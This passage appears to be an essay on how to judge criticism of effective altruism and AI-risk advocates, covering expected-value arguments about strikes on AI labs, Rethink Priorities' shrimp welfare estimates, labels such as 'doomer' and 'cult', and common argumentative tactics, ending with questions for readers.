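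A better defence of Brennan is that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI but doesn't explain how anyone would enforce it without threatening force. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is a precedent, but the UN Security Council condemned that raid, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Whether the proposal is prudent or monstrous depends mostly on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a strike had a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed five billion people, or 500 million expected deaths. To save that many of the eight billion people alive today in expectation, the strike would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 6 percentage points. Yudkowsky could easily believe that it would, since according to TIME he puts that chance at 99 per cent. The median expert in the 2022 forecasting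 tournament put the whole risk at 3 per cent, which is too low for any strike to reduce it by 6 points.

### "Shrimp over families"

Curi and Caputo quote the memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 as saying that effective altruism prioritises "shrimp over families". The best-known figures on how shrimp compare with people are in Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*. An animal's welfare range is the gap between the best and worst states it can experience, and Rethink Priorities expresses it as a fraction of the human gap. Its middle estimate for shrimp, after allowing for the chance that they feel nothing, is 0.031, though it calls its numbers "placeholders". The estimates run from 0 to 1.149, and a figure above 1 would mean that a shrimp feels more intensely than a person.

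Rethink Priorities' middle estimate of 0.031 for shrimp compares how intense a shrimp's and a person's experiences can be at one moment, not the value of their whole lives. Dividing 1 by 0.031 therefore doesn't show that a person is worth 32 shrimp. Rethink Priorities rejects this reading of its chicken estimate for the same reason. If a shrimp lives for six months and a person for 80 years, the middle estimate gives the person about 5,000 times the shrimp's capacity for welfare.

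The figures also depend on the assumptions that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain and that equal amounts of it count equally in any species. Rethink Priorities thinks people who reject the first assumption might cut the estimates by about two thirds. Those who believe human welfare matters more would cut them further.

Using these numbers doesn't require preferring a shrimp to a child, but there are a great many shrimp. Suppose new slaughtering equipment spares a million shrimp one hour each in the worst state a shrimp can experience. That is worth about 3.5 years of healthy human life on the middle estimate, 131 years on the highest and nothing on the lowest. Thorstad estimates that good global health charities provide a year of life for about $100. If that is right, a donor who trusts the middle estimate should buy the equipment only if it costs less than about $350.

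The memo's phrase is therefore false as a comparison of a shrimp with a family, but some effective altruists do help shrimp with money that could have helped people. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) thinks many of them trust the estimates too much. The word "families" also suggests that effective altruists neglect their own relatives, which is unrelated to the estimates.

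### Opposite uses of the same material

Just before his lines on rich and poor countries, Beckstead writes that he now considers suffering on factory farms much less important, relative to other problems, than he used to, because relieving it does little to shape the far future. Torres quotes him as evidence that longtermists would neglect poor foreigners. The memo accuses the same movement of putting foreigners before citizens and animals before people. Each charge may fit some people in the movement, but both can hardly fit the same people.

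Current Affairs and The Dossier tell similar stories about effective altruism. Both start with Singer, move on to earning to give and the trillions of people who might live in the future, mention Bankman-Fried, and warn that moral arithmetic can be used to excuse terrible acts. But Robinson, the socialist writing in Current Affairs, would rather tax the rich than rely on their donations, while The Dossier's writer wants people to put family, God and country first.

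When two critics rely on the same few examples, their agreement gives the reader no evidence beyond those examples, even if the critics have little else in common.

### Labels

Trump's allies want to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", according to Curi and Caputo. Yet Amodei builds advanced AI and has advertised its benefits, while Yudkowsky, who is also called a doomer, wants to stop anyone from building it. The label is useful shorthand only if writers reserve it for people who think AI will probably kill everyone. Haldar contrasts AI doomers with geneticists who regulated their own research "without advocating for airstriking labs", as if everyone who fears AI supported Yudkowsky's proposal.

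Refusing a label can also mislead. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on effective altruism's own forum, contrasts the way Anthropic's leaders disown the movement with the company's many ties to effective altruists, including Daniela Amodei's husband. Those ties are better evidence of what influenced Anthropic than the labels its leaders use for themselves.

### Religions and cults

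Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared AI with religion in detail in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied popular works by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found in them the same pattern as in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Believers feel trapped in a corrupt world, expect it to end soon, and look forward to a new one where they will have perfect bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the perfect body is a machine that holds a copied mind. Geraci also argued that such promises help their authors win prestige and research money.

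Comparing a technical forecast to a religious prophecy helps explain why the forecast can move people so deeply. It also gives critics signs to look for, such as believers who keep postponing the date. But rejecting a forecast because it resembles a religious one would be much like the genetic fallacy. A geologist who warns a town about its volcano also predicts destruction by fire, as some prophecies do, but that is no reason to dismiss the warning.

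The comparison to religion is not always hostile. Aeon's *Will humans be around in a billion years or a trillion?*, a profile of Bostrom, calls him "a secular Daniel". Torres describes the TESCREAL movements as a secular religion whose followers hope to build heaven themselves. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and is happy to call that a religion. If that counts as a religion, the word fits most hopeful reformers and does little to distinguish these movements from others.

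"Cult" is a more serious charge, since it suggests that leaders control their followers. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) quotes Matt Parlmer, the founder of a machine-tool company, who called Yudkowsky and like-minded people "hardline anti-AI cultists" and said they lacked technical knowledge and emotional balance. Even if he was right about that, it wouldn't make them a cult. The Dossier calls effective altruism "a secular cult" with a "priesthood". It also mentions science students, very rich patrons and a base in San Francisco, but many software start-ups have all three.

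Critics could more usefully ask whether a group's members can contradict their leaders, keep friends outside the group, and leave without losing their home and job. By former members' accounts, Leverage Research did badly on some of these points. A teacher who gives a tenth of her salary to charities GiveWell recommends and never meets another effective altruist is not under this kind of control.

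### Motives and thought experiments

Liron Shapira, who hosts a YouTube channel about AI risk, announced that he was registering as a Republican to make concern about extinction bipartisan. The Dossier presents this as typical deceit by effective altruists, who it says will lie whenever lying seems useful. But Shapira gave his reason in public, so his announcement is weak evidence of deceit. Bankman-Fried is much stronger evidence that someone in the movement lied. If critics treat every honest statement as a disguised lie, nothing could count against their accusation.

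Motives matter most when readers have to take someone's word. If nobody else can test an AI company's unreleased model, the company's interest in selling it is a good reason to doubt its claim that the model is safe. Readers can check Thorstad's equation for themselves, so it doesn't matter why he wrote it. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor who dismissed what effective altruists say about AI safety as "bullshit". His investment in an AI company is a reason not to rely on his opinion, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

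Thought experiments can also be mistaken for plans. Brennan points out that philosophers constantly discuss repugnant choices, such as whether to tell a Nazi the truth about Jews hiding in the basement. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for arguing that it is better to torture one person than to let an unimaginably large number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Nobody will ever face that choice, so the argument doesn't show what Yudkowsky plans to do. But Brennan admits that effective altruists and rationalists are unusually willing to act on philosophical conclusions, and that this willingness is the danger. Bankman-Fried said he would bet the Earth on a coin toss, and he turned out to run his business in much the same way.

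Critics can use a thought experiment to test a principle. MacAskill once defended taking a job at a harmful company by arguing that someone less generous would otherwise fill it. He considered whether the same argument would justify becoming a concentration camp guard, and said that some jobs are too immoral for anyone to take. Robinson and Torres reply that he gives no good reason for treating guards and petrochemical workers differently. Their objection is legitimate, and it doesn't depend on believing that he would recommend working in a camp.

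The Dossier misdescribes a 2015 article in which MacAskill and Amanda Askell argued that killing predators such as lions could reduce animal suffering. It says the killing would save farm animals like chickens, but the article was about the wild animals that lions eat. The Dossier names no one who has acted on the idea.

### How defenders argue

Rationalists use the term "motte-and-bailey" for defending a modest claim when someone attacks a bold one. Robinson complains that effective altruists do this when they ask how anyone could object to helping others effectively. Brennan does something similar in reply to Torres, correctly pointing out that anyone who worries about climate change already cares about future people. But Torres objects to the claim that future people outweigh nearly everything else. Beckstead's thesis defends a version of that claim.

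Brennan also says that philosophers in these movements generally regard arguments from tiny probabilities as unwelcome paradoxes. Yet Karnofsky writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that effective altruists commonly think even a tiny reduction in the odds of extinction deserves all the attention and resources they can give it. He is unsure about this himself and worries about AI mostly because he thinks the risk is very large. Someone in his position can defend the modest claim without retreating, because he never relied on the bold claim about tiny reductions.

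Defenders also attribute criticism to the critic's past. Brennan calls the subject "a personal issue for Torres", a former longtermist, though most of Brennan's article deals with the arguments. Others treat Torres as a former colleague with a grudge. A grudge would be a reason to be cautious about Torres's account of a private conversation, but anyone can look up what Beckstead wrote. Former members also know things that outsiders don't. Effective altruists who dismiss them for having a personal stake often have careers in the movement themselves.

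Another common reply is that effective altruists welcome criticism. In 2022 they ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for it. This is more than most movements do, but paying for an objection doesn't answer it. GiveWell's search for its own mistakes is more impressive, because it led GiveWell to cut its estimate for bed nets by at least a fifth.

### Questions to ask

- What do the sentences around the quotation add, and has the critic left out a qualifier?
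- Was the author recommending something, or only testing a principle?
- Who else in the movement believes it, and has anyone acted on it?
- Would the same label or comparison also fit groups that the critic admires?
- Can readers check the argument themselves, or do they have to trust the person making it?
- Do defenders answer the claim that the critic attacked or a milder one, and have they changed anything as a result?
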